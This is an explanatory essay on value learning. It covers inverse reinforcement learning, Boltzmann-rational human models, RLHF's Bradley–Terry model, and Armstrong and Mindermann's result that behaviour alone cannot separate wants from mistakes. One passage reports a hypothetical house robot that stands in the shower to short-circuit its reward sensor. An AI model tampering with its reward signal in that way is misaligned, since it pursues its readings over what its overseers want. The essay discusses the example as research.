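# Inferring a person's objective from their signals when the way they choose those signals is unknown

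## The problem and the terms needed to state it

A robot or software assistant can help a person only as far as it has some description of what that person wants. Engineers can write this description by hand, but they tend to leave out things that matter, so much research has the machine infer it from what the person does, picks, rates, corrects or says. These signals always depend on both what the person wants and how they choose which signals to give, and the machine observes neither directly.

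Suppose a user of a film service has watched four westerns this month. The most obvious explanation is that the user likes westerns, but other kinds of user could leave the same log. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who is still discovering their own taste and tries a range of genres before settling on thrillers. Four westerns would be weak evidence of that user's taste. Another user might click on whatever is at the top of the screen. A third might not care for these four films and watch them only so that the service will learn to offer better westerns. These users would want different recommendations, so the problem is how the service should interpret the log when it does not know which kind of user produced it.

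### Terms

The *objective* is what the person wants brought about. A *reward function*, R, represents it formally by giving each state and action a number for how good it is by the person's standards. When R belongs to a family of functions with adjustable parameters, θ stands for those parameters. A *signal* is anything the person does that the agent treats as evidence of the objective. A *policy*, π, is a rule, possibly random, for what a person or agent does in each situation, and its *value* is the expected total reward from following it.

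In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the process that turns a person's objective into behaviour the *planner*, p. It maps a reward function R to a policy π, so that π = p(R). The planner includes all of a person's competence, biases and habits. A chess novice and a grandmaster may have the same objective, to win, and differ only in p. The agent trying to infer R sees π or a few samples from it. Many pairs of planner and reward function yield the same policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone is not enough to identify the right pair.

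Since the agent does not know the planner, it has to work with an assumption about it. A *human model* is the agent's assumption about how likely each signal is, given each possible objective. If the model does not contain the way the person in fact chooses, it suffers from *misspecification*. The cost of acting on a wrong reading is *regret*, the value lost by following one policy instead of the best one for the true objective:

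Regret(π, R) = V(π\*, R) − V(π, R)

Here V is value and π\* is the best policy for R. An agent has zero regret if it behaves ideally, judged by the person's objective, even if its estimate of R is wrong in ways that never affect a decision.

### From a signal to a belief about the objective

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the reverse problem, which Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Assuming that the behaviour is optimal is already a strong model of how the person chooses actions.

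Even with that strong model, a person's signals seldom identify a single objective. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a person who keeps choosing an action that leads, by chance, to any of three states. The reward might lie in any one of the three, since each possibility explains the behaviour. They therefore have the agent assign a probability to every candidate reward function and revise these probabilities as signals come in.

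The revision takes three steps. The agent starts with a prior, P(R), which is how plausible each reward function was before any signal arrived. For each R it then works out the likelihood, P(signal | R), which is how probable this signal would be from a person with that objective. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(R | signal) = P(signal | R) × P(R) / P(signal)

The denominator is the same for every R, so it only scales the results to add up to one. The agent's belief changes according to the ratio of likelihoods. A signal twice as probable under one objective as under another doubles the odds in favour of the first. With several signals, the agent multiplies their likelihoods if the signals are independent once R is fixed.

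Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person is trying to collect as much reward as possible and that the person's policy does not change over time. The film user who is still sampling genres violates both assumptions. When the assumptions hold, the agent does not need to choose a single reward function. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the lowest expected loss is optimal for the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities.

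All of the agent's beliefs about how people choose enter through the likelihood. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that replacing one model of the person with another changes only the likelihood function. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to get a likelihood for R, the agent must average over the planners the person might have, weighting each by its probability, and that without these probabilities the likelihood has no definite value.

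The usual way to fill the gap is to assume *Boltzmann rationality*, which means that people choose an option with probability proportional to exp(β × its value). The parameter β measures how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they pick the best option almost every time. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) justifies the formula as the distribution that adds the fewest assumptions (the one with maximum entropy) when all we know about a person is that their choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. The formula has long been used in psychology and economics, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still adopts it as the standard model of the person giving demonstrations.

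### Tea on seven mornings, coffee on three

A person drinks tea on 7 of 10 mornings and coffee on the other 3, with both always in the cupboard. An agent wants to know which drink they value more, and by how much. For two options the Boltzmann formula reduces to

P(tea) / P(coffee) = exp(β × (value of tea − value of coffee))

The observed ratio is 7/3. Taking logarithms gives a value gap of ln(7/3)/β, or about 0.85/β, which depends on β, and we cannot determine β from the ten mornings.

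| How the person chooses | Value of tea minus value of coffee |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 | 0.85 |
| Boltzmann-rational with β = 2 | 0.42 |
| Reliably picks what they like less (β = −1) | −0.85 |
| From a habit unrelated to value | Any number at all |

The counts are the same in all four rows. The disagreement between β = 1 and β = 2 does not matter if the agent only has to choose what to brew, since the person prefers tea either way. It matters when the agent has to trade tea against something else. If the tea has run out and a trip to the shop would make the person worse off by 0.6 on the same scale, the trip is worth making at a gap of 0.85 (β = 1) but not at 0.42 (β = 2).

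The negative β describes a familiar pattern in a single kind of choice, such as when someone keeps giving in to a drink they would, on reflection, rather have skipped, though it looks contrived as a description of a whole person. An agent that assumes this person is a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 serves tea every day, with a regret of 0.85 each morning.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. Suppose the agent considers only two possibilities, that tea is better by 0.85 or that coffee is better by 0.85, and starts at even odds. With β = 1, the probability of choosing tea each morning is 0.7 if tea is better and 0.3 if coffee is better. Seven teas and three coffees in ten mornings then favour tea by a factor of (7/3)⁴, about 30, and the agent becomes 97% sure that tea is better. With β = −1, the same ten mornings make it 97% sure that coffee is better. If the person acts from habit, both hypotheses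 make the counts equally likely and the agent stays at 50%.

With only ten mornings, the standard error on the logarithm of the odds is about 0.69, nearly as large as the estimate of 0.85. A thousand mornings in the same proportion would reduce the standard error to 0.07, but the table would not change, because each row would fit the larger sample as well as it fits the smaller one.

### Treating every signal as a choice

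Tea or coffee is plainly a choice between two options. A sentence, a shove or a hand on the off switch is less plainly so, and for years researchers built a separate method for each. Jeon and colleagues put them into one scheme, which they call reward-rational choice. It needs two ingredients. One is the set of options from which the person chose, even if nobody ever laid those options out. The other is a *grounding*, written ψ, which translates each option into behaviour by the agent, because a reward function scores behaviour and cannot score a sentence or a button press directly. With both in hand, the likelihood of any signal c from the set of options C is the Boltzmann formula again:

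P(c | R, C) = exp(β × R(ψ(c))) / the sum of exp(β × R(ψ(c′))) over every option c′ in C

Where an option translates into a range of possible behaviours, the formula uses their average reward.

| Signal | What the person chose from | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every course of action open to them | That course of action |
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | The behaviour itself |
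| Physical correction | Every push they could have given the robot | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Instruction in words | Every sentence they might have used | All behaviours that fit the sentence, equally likely |
| Stated goal (a reward function written by a designer) | Every reward function the designer might have written | What the robot does in training under that function |
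| Praise or rebuke | Praise, rebuke | What the robot did; what the person had expected it to do |
| Switching off | Off, or leaving it alone | Stopping on the spot; carrying on as planned |

The denominator matters because it compares the chosen signal with the others the person could have sent. Jeon and colleagues give the example of the instruction "Do not go into the water", which a robot could satisfy by never moving. Under a reward function that favours standing still, "stay there" would score higher, so the person would be unlikely to mention the water. On hearing the instruction about water, the robot can therefore lower the probability it assigns to that reward function. By the same formula, pressing the off switch is evidence that whatever the robot was about to do was worse than doing nothing.

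The scheme also makes it easy to pool signals by multiplying their likelihoods, with a separate β for each type of signal. But it cannot supply the option set. When the options are implicit, the agent has to guess them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a bad guess can produce a worse inference. For example, if the tea drinker's coffee tin was empty on seven of the ten mornings, they took coffee every time they could, and the right conclusion is that they prefer coffee, not tea as the raw counts suggest.

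Comparisons have by far the largest industrial use of any signal in the table. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's judgements and then trains a system to score well on it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) describes the pipeline. Developers train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. In early 2023, "post-training" mostly meant RLHF. Lambert says RLHF is now one part of post-training, and the dominant method for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

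The human model inside RLHF is usually the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. This is Boltzmann choice with two options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that economists know it as the binary logit model. Developers fit it as economists do, by finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. β does not appear separately because it merges with the scale of the rewards, much as the ten mornings of choices determined only the product of β and the value gap. The same survey notes that the comparisons, unlike the tea drinker's choices, come from many evaluators. Pooling them yields a single score that reflects how the developers sampled and combined the judgements, and the score may not match what any one person wants.

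### Noise, bias and meaning

An agent can fail to know how a person produced a signal in at least three ways, which call for different remedies. Preference labels for a language model illustrate all three. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these labels as judgements that people make under instructions, in a cultural context, under time pressure and with some ambiguity about what the question is.

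A hurried labeller sometimes clicks the wrong answer. If these mistakes are random noise, the better answer still gets more clicks once there are enough labels, and β measures how quickly this happens.

The textbook also notes that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. This is a bias, an error that always pushes in the same direction, so more labels only make the agent more confident in a false conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann list other systematic errors, including inconsistency over time, loss aversion, forgetfulness, planning too few steps ahead and false beliefs. An agent that assumes the person's errors are only random noise will interpret a repeated mistake as a preference.

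The agent may also misunderstand what a signal was meant to convey. A labeller who picks the shorter of two answers may have been judging accuracy, tone, or compliance with a guideline about length. Even if the labeller makes no error, the agent will misread the choice if it assumes the wrong criterion. Praise and rebuke can also be misread. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did relative to what they expected, so a rebuke for decent work may come from someone who expected excellent work. A person may also choose an action to teach the agent something rather than for the action's own results, and an agent that assumes the action was chosen for its results will then misjudge its worth.

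More data deals with noise, but correcting for bias requires knowledge about the person, and resolving unclear meaning requires knowledge about the situation and its conventions. Recording more of the same signals doesn't provide either kind of knowledge. Jeon and colleagues warn that if the robot's model of the person is wrong, learning from that person may leave it with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

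### One task, or a person's values as a whole

How much of this an agent must work out depends on its purpose. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Paul Christiano describes two ends of a range. A narrow learner works out the subgoals a person is pursuing now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. An ambitious learner works out what the person wants over the very long term, well enough that it could go on pursuing their goals if they died tomorrow.

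A narrow learner can sometimes do without a planner. An agent that imitates the tea drinker, setting out tea on seven mornings in ten and coffee on three, serves them about as well as they serve themselves, whichever row of the table is true, because it copies both what they want and the mistakes they make. To do *better* than the person, the agent has to distinguish the wants from the mistakes, and the best action then depends on which of the four rows is true. Most work on IRL has in practice aimed at narrow learning, meaning imitation with a little generalisation.

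The ambitious end also has its own problems. Christiano points out that people are unsure and inconsistent about questions such as how to weigh their own welfare against others', and he doubts that there is a single fact about what a person wants in many of these cases. An ambitious learner would also have to extend its findings to questions on which people have barely formed a view, such as which kinds of creatures matter.

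Whether narrow learning is enough is disputed. The worry is that a sufficiently capable machine could make much better long-term plans than humans can, that people will eventually want to use those plans, and that knowing today's subgoals won't be enough for this. Christiano thinks the narrow approach can achieve more than it first appears. People have some clear, far-reaching subgoals, such as staying in effective control of the AI systems they deploy or better understanding what they want, and a machine could learn and serve these without settling any deep question about value. It could also help a person deliberate with fewer errors and leave the conclusions to the person. He concedes that the relationship between narrow learning and the control of very capable systems is not well understood. Even his far-reaching subgoals require the agent to learn a robust notion of "meaningful control",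 which it would also have to learn from people's signals.

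## Why behaviour alone does not separate wants from mistakes

An agent that knew the person's planner exactly would still be unsure about some features of the objective. More varied observations remove most of this milder uncertainty, but not uncertainty about the planner.

### What stays open when the planner is known

Suppose the agent knows that the person always takes the best available action. Tripling every reward doesn't change which action is best, and neither does adding a constant to the reward at every step, provided the person can't make the task longer or shorter. Behaviour therefore can't determine the scale or the zero point of the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann call this "representational" unidentifiability, a term from Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and regard it as harmless because the person's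 ranking of outcomes does not change.

A reward function that is zero everywhere also fits the person's behaviour, since every action is then equally good. Ng and Russell's method avoids this answer by looking for the reward function under which the person's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule for choosing among the candidates does not follow from the data.

Shaping terms are harder to spot. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and define

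R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. The discount γ is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step it is delayed. When we add up the discounted rewards along a path, the γΦ(s′) from each step cancels the −Φ(s) from the next, so the Φ terms sum to −Φ(starting state). The person cannot change where they started, so R′ ranks all policies the same way R does.

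For example, R′ might give a walker about five points for entering a park and subtract about five when she leaves. Her best route is the same as if the park had no effect on her reward. The difference matters if the agent stores rewards by state and action only, because it then subtracts the points for walking to the gate. If someone later locks the gate, the agent will still subtract five points when she tries it, even though she is still in the park and has lost nothing.

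Some wants never show in behaviour because the occasion never arises. A person who lives far from any lake gives no sign of how much she would enjoy swimming. Amin and Singh call this "experimental" unidentifiability, and an agent can resolve it by observing optimal behaviour in a set of environments that covers every way actions might lead to new states. Far fewer environments can be enough if the person is a Boltzmann chooser with a known β, because the frequencies of her choices then show how much better one action is than another, not just which is best. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that for such a person, two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount rates, can determine the reward function up to a constant.

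All of these results assume that the agent knows the planner.

### Every objective fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption but let the agent know the environment and the human policy π perfectly. The agent can predict what the person would do in any situation, so it has nothing more to learn by watching. Since speaking is an action, π also covers whatever the person would answer if asked. The agent only has to split π into a planner p and a reward function R. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the person if p(R) = π.

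Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

The proof is trivial, but it means that even complete knowledge of what a person would do rules out no objective. For example, a grandmaster's games are compatible with a wish to lose every game, if the grandmaster's planner (the process that selects actions given an objective) responds to that wish by choosing strong moves.

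The second half of the theorem is that for any planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. An agent that starts from the wrong planner may therefore never see behaviour that contradicts its assumption. If it assumes that the person is perfectly rational, it will find a reward function under which every mistake was intended. The essay *Policy Alignment* points out that if the agent instead estimates the person's rationality along with their preferences, it can assign the person any values.

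Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises about what is. A person's reward function is a standard for what ought to happen, so the agent can't infer it from facts about their behaviour without a premise about the planner.

### The cost of not knowing

An agent that cannot find out R might still look for a policy that does reasonably well under every candidate for R. A theorem from a related problem limits how well this can work. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot whose reward channel may be faulty. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, because this short-circuits its sensor. The robot might conclude that the shower reading is false and bake cakes instead, but it cannot rule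 out that the shower reading is correct and the cake reading is false.

One proof takes rewards between 0 and 1 and pairs each possible world with a mirror image, in which the true reward is 1 − R instead of R and the fault in the channel is reversed to match. The robot gets the same readings in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both.

1. If a policy collects a total of G over t steps in the original world, it collects t − G in the mirror world.
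2. Let M be the most that any policy could collect in the original world and m the least. The most that any policy could collect in the mirror world is then t − m.
3. The policy's regret is M − G in the original world. In the mirror world it is (t − m) − (t − G), which equals G − m.
4. These two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more.

M − m is the largest regret that any policy could have in that world. If we pick the world where this gap is widest, we get the bound for every policy π:

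max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R))

Armstrong and Mindermann extend the bound to inference from behaviour. The planner takes the place of the faulty channel, so their agent sees a corrupted version of the best policy, whereas the robot saw a corrupted version of the true reward.

The tea drinker example illustrates the bound. Suppose tea is either better than coffee by 0.85 or worse by 0.85, and the agent can't tell which. If it always serves tea, it risks a regret of 0.85 each morning. If it alternates, it loses an average of 0.425 a morning in either case, and no other schedule can guarantee a smaller loss. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example with two states, only one of which has any value. The best an agent can do is alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value. The paper also proves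 more generally that no policy does well in the worst case once the set of candidate reward functions is rich enough.

An agent that hedges between R and −R has a regret of half of M − m. An agent that settles on R and maximises it when the true reward is −R follows the worst available policy, so its regret is the full M − m.

Everitt and colleagues do not find their theorem surprising, since if any fault is possible, the readings have no connection with the true reward. They then consider designers who can vouch for the readings in some states and put an upper limit on how many of the other states are faulty. Agents that learn only from the reward signal can still suffer near-maximal regret, even in environments chosen to be easy. Agents with richer data, such as evidence about one state gathered while in another, can sometimes overcome the problem completely. A similar restriction for people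 would be a list, which someone would have to supply, of situations in which the agent may take their choices at face value.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Researchers usually get around results of this kind by preferring simple hypotheses. In their main contribution, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference, known as Occam's razor, does not rule out a planner that turns a wish to lose into brilliant chess, even though such a planner seems contrived.

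They measure a pair's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. In the usual prior built on this measure, each extra bit of length halves a hypothesis's probability. They then construct three pairs, called "degenerate" because they fit any policy.

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the person | What an agent serving this reward would do |
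|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: outputs π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing and acts by rote | Anything, since all actions are equal |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Always does exactly what they want | Copy the person, mistakes included |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Always does what they want least | Anything except what the person would do |

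In a short talk about the result, Armstrong used the greedy reading as his example. He said the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be of the type "humans are fully rational", which would mean that every decision in our lives was the best one we could have made.

The degenerate pairs are simple because a program for any compatible pair (p, R) can be turned into a program for each of them with a few more instructions. Applying p to R gives π. The indifferent planner outputs π whatever its input. The greedy planner is a short search for the largest number, and its reward function returns 1 if the action matches π and 0 otherwise. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair, where c is the small number of bits these steps add in a given programming language.

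The construction also works on the correct answer. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the reward function before using it, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The pair (−p, −R) predicts the same behaviour as (p, R) because the two minus signs cancel. Adding a few instructions turns a program for one pair into a program for the other. So even if a simplicity prior led the agent to the right pair, the pair with the exact opposite objective would be almost as simple. An agent that maximised −R would always work against the person.

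If reversing the signs adds even ten bits to the length, the prior makes the reversed pair about a thousand times less probable, and no further behaviour could overturn this. But the ten bits come from the programming language and have nothing to do with the person. In a language where "find the smallest" is as short to write as "find the largest", the two pairs are about equally long.

### The part that is a conjecture

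For languages that meet their condition on c, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length and that (−p, −R) is about as long as (p, R). They only conjecture that the pair we would regard as correct is longer than the degenerate ones. This would be hard to prove because they call a pair "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgements about what is rational, and a formal definition of that would probably solve the whole problem.

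One argument for the conjecture is that a reasonable pair must contain a lot of detail. In experiments on anchoring, people who had just thought about the last digits of their social security number offered more or less for goods depending on those digits. A reasonable planner would have to specify the size of this effect for each person and product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what counts as a bias also vary. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, people have tried for thousands of years to give an explicit account of human rationality without finding a simple procedure for inferring wants from behaviour.

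All of this makes it likely that the reasonable pair is complicated. But the conjecture needs it to be more complicated than π, which is itself very complicated because it is the output of a human brain. The shortest program that generates a person's behaviour might work by applying the reasonable planner to the reasonable reward function. The reasonable pair would then have the minimum length, and the degenerate pairs, which have to contain π, would be slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs do not rule this out.

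"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues that a reasonable pair of planner and reward function contains information that the person's policy, π, lacks. We can use the pair to calculate how far the person falls short of the best possible action in every situation. The indifferent and greedy pairs make that shortfall zero everywhere, so they don't need to store anything about it. The reasonable pair must therefore have a longer description, unless some short procedure can extract the shortfalls from π alone. The paper treats the fact that nobody has found such a procedure as an indication, not a proof, that none exists.

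I think the conjecture is more likely true than false, because I doubt that a brain works by feeding a reward function to a planner. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the idea that approximate maximisation of preferences describes human behaviour well. If it is right, the shortest description of a person's behaviour may contain no reward function.

 

### What the result owes to the choice of language

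The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their result is false in some languages, such as one in which the single character "0" encodes the reasonable pair and every other pair takes a very long program. Lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. They therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, meaning those that can run a planner, wrap a policy and reverse a sign in at most c bits, for a c that seems intuitively low. Given this definition, the closeness of the degenerate pairs follows almost immediately, so the argument depends mainly on whether the definition is fair. It probably is, since common programming languages express all of these operations in a line or two, though what makes a language reasonable in general is an old open question.

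Another possible fix is to measure complexity by running time as well as program length. A naive implementation of the greedy pair is slow because the planner has to check every action, and each check runs the whole policy again. The indifferent planner ignores its input, so it runs about as fast as π. However, Armstrong and Mindermann show that the greedy planner can be nearly as fast if it can read the program that computes the reward function, because it can then find the policy inside and run it once. They also consider requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes all three standard pairs, but it should still allow a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

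One of the three NeurIPS 2018 reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper complained that it made strong claims about human behaviour without an experiment involving human participants. The same reviewer pointed out that people generally use IRL to copy someone who is good at a task, and that existing methods do this well enough without recovering the true reward. This is a fair defence of IRL only when the goal is imitation.

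Another reviewer thought the regret bound added little to the theorem of Everitt and colleagues and that the authors should emphasise simplicity. The reviewer also criticised the submitted proof for assuming that the reasonable pair was more complex than π by five times an unspecified constant. If the constant was large, the assumption was strong, and the degenerate pairs were merely among an enormous number of fairly simple ones. The authors' reply persuaded the reviewer to raise the score. The published text replaces that assumption with the conjecture, but it also gives no numerical value for c.

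### Unlimited data and the model of mistakes

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem about program length. In his "easy goal inference problem", an agent has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this version wide open.

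Christiano argues that judging a model by its accuracy, the usual standard, leads only to imitation. To do more than imitate, the agent needs a model of the person's mistakes so that it can decide which parts of their behaviour to discard and which to keep. In his words, the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." More data can't identify the right error model, because two that predict the same behaviour are equally accurate.

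He expects ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour, but this would leave the problem of separating wants from mistakes unsolved. Simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains where people are nearly rational, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts they will be good enough for designing a city or running a company. He also doesn't expect cognitive science to settle the matter. The most likely principled account of what the human brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which would not tell us what a person wants. Research might also show that the question is not well defined.

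### The assumptions people share

People work out what other people want, and they often agree about it. If a man walks into a glass door, onlookers don't conclude that he wanted to hit his head. The impossibility result applies to onlookers as much as to a machine, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that onlookers must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. These *normative assumptions*, as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, include beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour.

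This explains how people infer what others want, but it doesn't give a machine the assumptions it needs to do the same. The inference feels easy to people, as walking and seeing do, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be just as hard to write as an algorithm as those are. Asking people to judge their own rationality doesn't avoid the difficulty, because their answers change with even the order of the questions. The agent may not need the full list of assumptions, though. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of normative assumptions, combined with enough data, will determine the rest, and later work on learning people's biases tries out particular sets.

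Economists face the same problem when they infer what people want from what they choose. Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference does this by assuming that people choose rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this as a useful approximation but note that people who fail to reach a goal they could have reached did not necessarily want to fail. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), ask when choices can expose a mistake. Suppose that after a run of heads from a fair coin, someone accepts worse odds to bet on tails than to bet on heads. They may believe that tails is due. But someone who knows the odds could make the same bets because they value money more when the coin lands tails. The bets reveal a false belief if we make a very plausible assumption about what the person wants, which is that a dollar is worth the same to them whichever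 way the coin lands.

Philosophers face the same problem when they ask how to interpret a stranger from scratch. Donald Davidson observed that we can't tell what a speaker means without knowing what they believe, or what they believe without knowing what they mean. He proposed a principle of charity, by which we interpret the speaker as mostly right by our own standards. David Lewis, in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and asks how these facts determine his beliefs, his desires and the meaning of his words. Lewis relies on several constraints, including that Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of what he does and that they should be roughly those that someone with his history ought to have. These constraints serve the same purpose as normative assumptions, and Lewis needs them even though his interpreter knows the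 physical state of Karl's brain.

### Evidence from inside the head

The theorems concern behaviour, but two people who behave identically may still choose their actions in different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice holds a full house, kings over tens, which only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat. Bob is unlikely to have that pair, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet.

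She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win a large pot, and have concluded from his manner that he holds the tens. These objectives are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. We could tell them apart if we could read her decision procedure. In the first case she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while in the second she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half.

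This provides evidence beyond what π contains, and it could separate a pair (p, R) from its negative, but only if we know what the parts of the procedure stand for. In a computer program, a variable labelled as the probability of winning may not represent that probability. A brain has no labels, so someone has to decide which pattern of activity counts as an estimate and which as a goal. We could also watch Alice on other evenings, for instance when she knows what Bob holds. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would settle the matter in practice for a human Alice, but only because we already make many normative assumptions about other people's behaviour.

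### Scoring an objective by how hard it is to achieve

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, has proposed a way to get objectives out of behaviour that does not require a separate model of the planner. An objective scores well if it is short to describe and if few random policies would achieve it as well as the person does. For a utility function U, which gives a value to the whole course of events, the score is

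score(U) = 2^(−K(U)) / Pr(a random policy does at least as well by U as the person does)

K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program for U. The base-2 logarithm of the score is g − K(U), where g is the number of bits by which the person's success exceeds luck.

We can try this on the tea drinker's ten mornings, using random policies in which a fair coin toss decides each day's choice. The description lengths below are rough and include only what distinguishes one objective from another.

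| Objective | Random policies that do as well | g, in bits | Description, in bits | g minus description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much tea as possible | 17% | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| As much coffee as possible | 95% | 0.1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Exactly this sequence of drinks | 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Nothing at all | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom two rows, which correspond to the greedy and indifferent pairs, no longer score highest. An objective that only restates the behaviour takes as many bits to describe as it gains in apparent success. The measure also separates tea from coffee, which are each other's negatives here, so it breaks the tie between R and −R that simplicity could not.

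The score breaks the tie by assuming competence, so it would favour tea on these ten mornings even if the person reliably picks the drink they like less. This assumption is still weaker than Boltzmann rationality with a known β, because it allows mistakes of any form as long as the person does much better than chance overall. Kosoy herself suspects that the utility function becomes somewhat ambiguous when the person is not a perfect agent. The essay *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* also has to identify competence before it can identify a goal. It first measures an agent's capability by its success at acquiring things useful for almost any goal, such as energy, and then looks for goals in the differences between equally capable agents.

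The competence assumption gives the wrong answer when a mistake is both regular and easy to describe. Suppose someone always eats whatever is at eye level in the cupboard and regrets it. "Eat what is at eye level" is a short description, and few random policies would match it so consistently. It would therefore score highly as something this person wants.

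## Assuming a fixed model of the person, and what errors in it cost

Most methods for inferring a person's objective fix one model of how the person chooses signals before any signals arrive. They then invert the model by finding the objective that makes the observed signals most probable. New signals change the estimate of the objective but never the model.

The usual choice of model is Boltzmann rationality. Some methods assume instead that the person always takes the best action, and others assume *maximum causal entropy*, under which the person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. All of these models are much simpler than people. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology.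 They also cite evidence that human data differs observably from data generated by the standard models. A designer should therefore expect the model to be wrong, and needs to know how much error this will cause in the agent's estimate of the objective.

### How more data can make an agent surer of a mistake

Suppose a robot sees three options, A, B and C. The person can see only B and C, and picks B nine times in ten. The robot assumes the person is a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 who is picking from all three.

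The robot correctly infers that B is better than C by ln 9, or about 2.2, because the person chooses B nine times as often as C. The choices contain no information about A, but the robot believes the person keeps passing it over. We can compare two hypotheses, one in which A is better than B by 2.2 and one in which A is only as good as C.

| | A is the best option | A is only as good as C |
|---|---|---|
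| exp(value) of A, B and C | 81, 9, 1 | 1, 9, 1 |
| Probability the robot gives to a choice of B | 9/91 | 9/11 |
| Probability the robot gives to a choice of C | 1/91 | 1/11 |

Under the robot's model, whichever option the person takes is 91/11, or about 8.3, times as probable if A is poor. Starting from even odds, the robot reaches 566 to 1 against A after three choices and more than a billion to one after ten, while a robot that knew what the person could see would stay at even odds. If A is the best option, the person loses 2.2 every time the robot brings B.

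An agent can sometimes notice that none of its hypotheses fits the data, but here one fits perfectly. If A is bad enough, the robot's model predicts B nine times in ten and C once in ten, which is what the robot observes. In general, as data accumulate, the agent becomes more certain of whichever objective makes its model's predictions closest to the observed frequencies, whether or not that objective is the true one.

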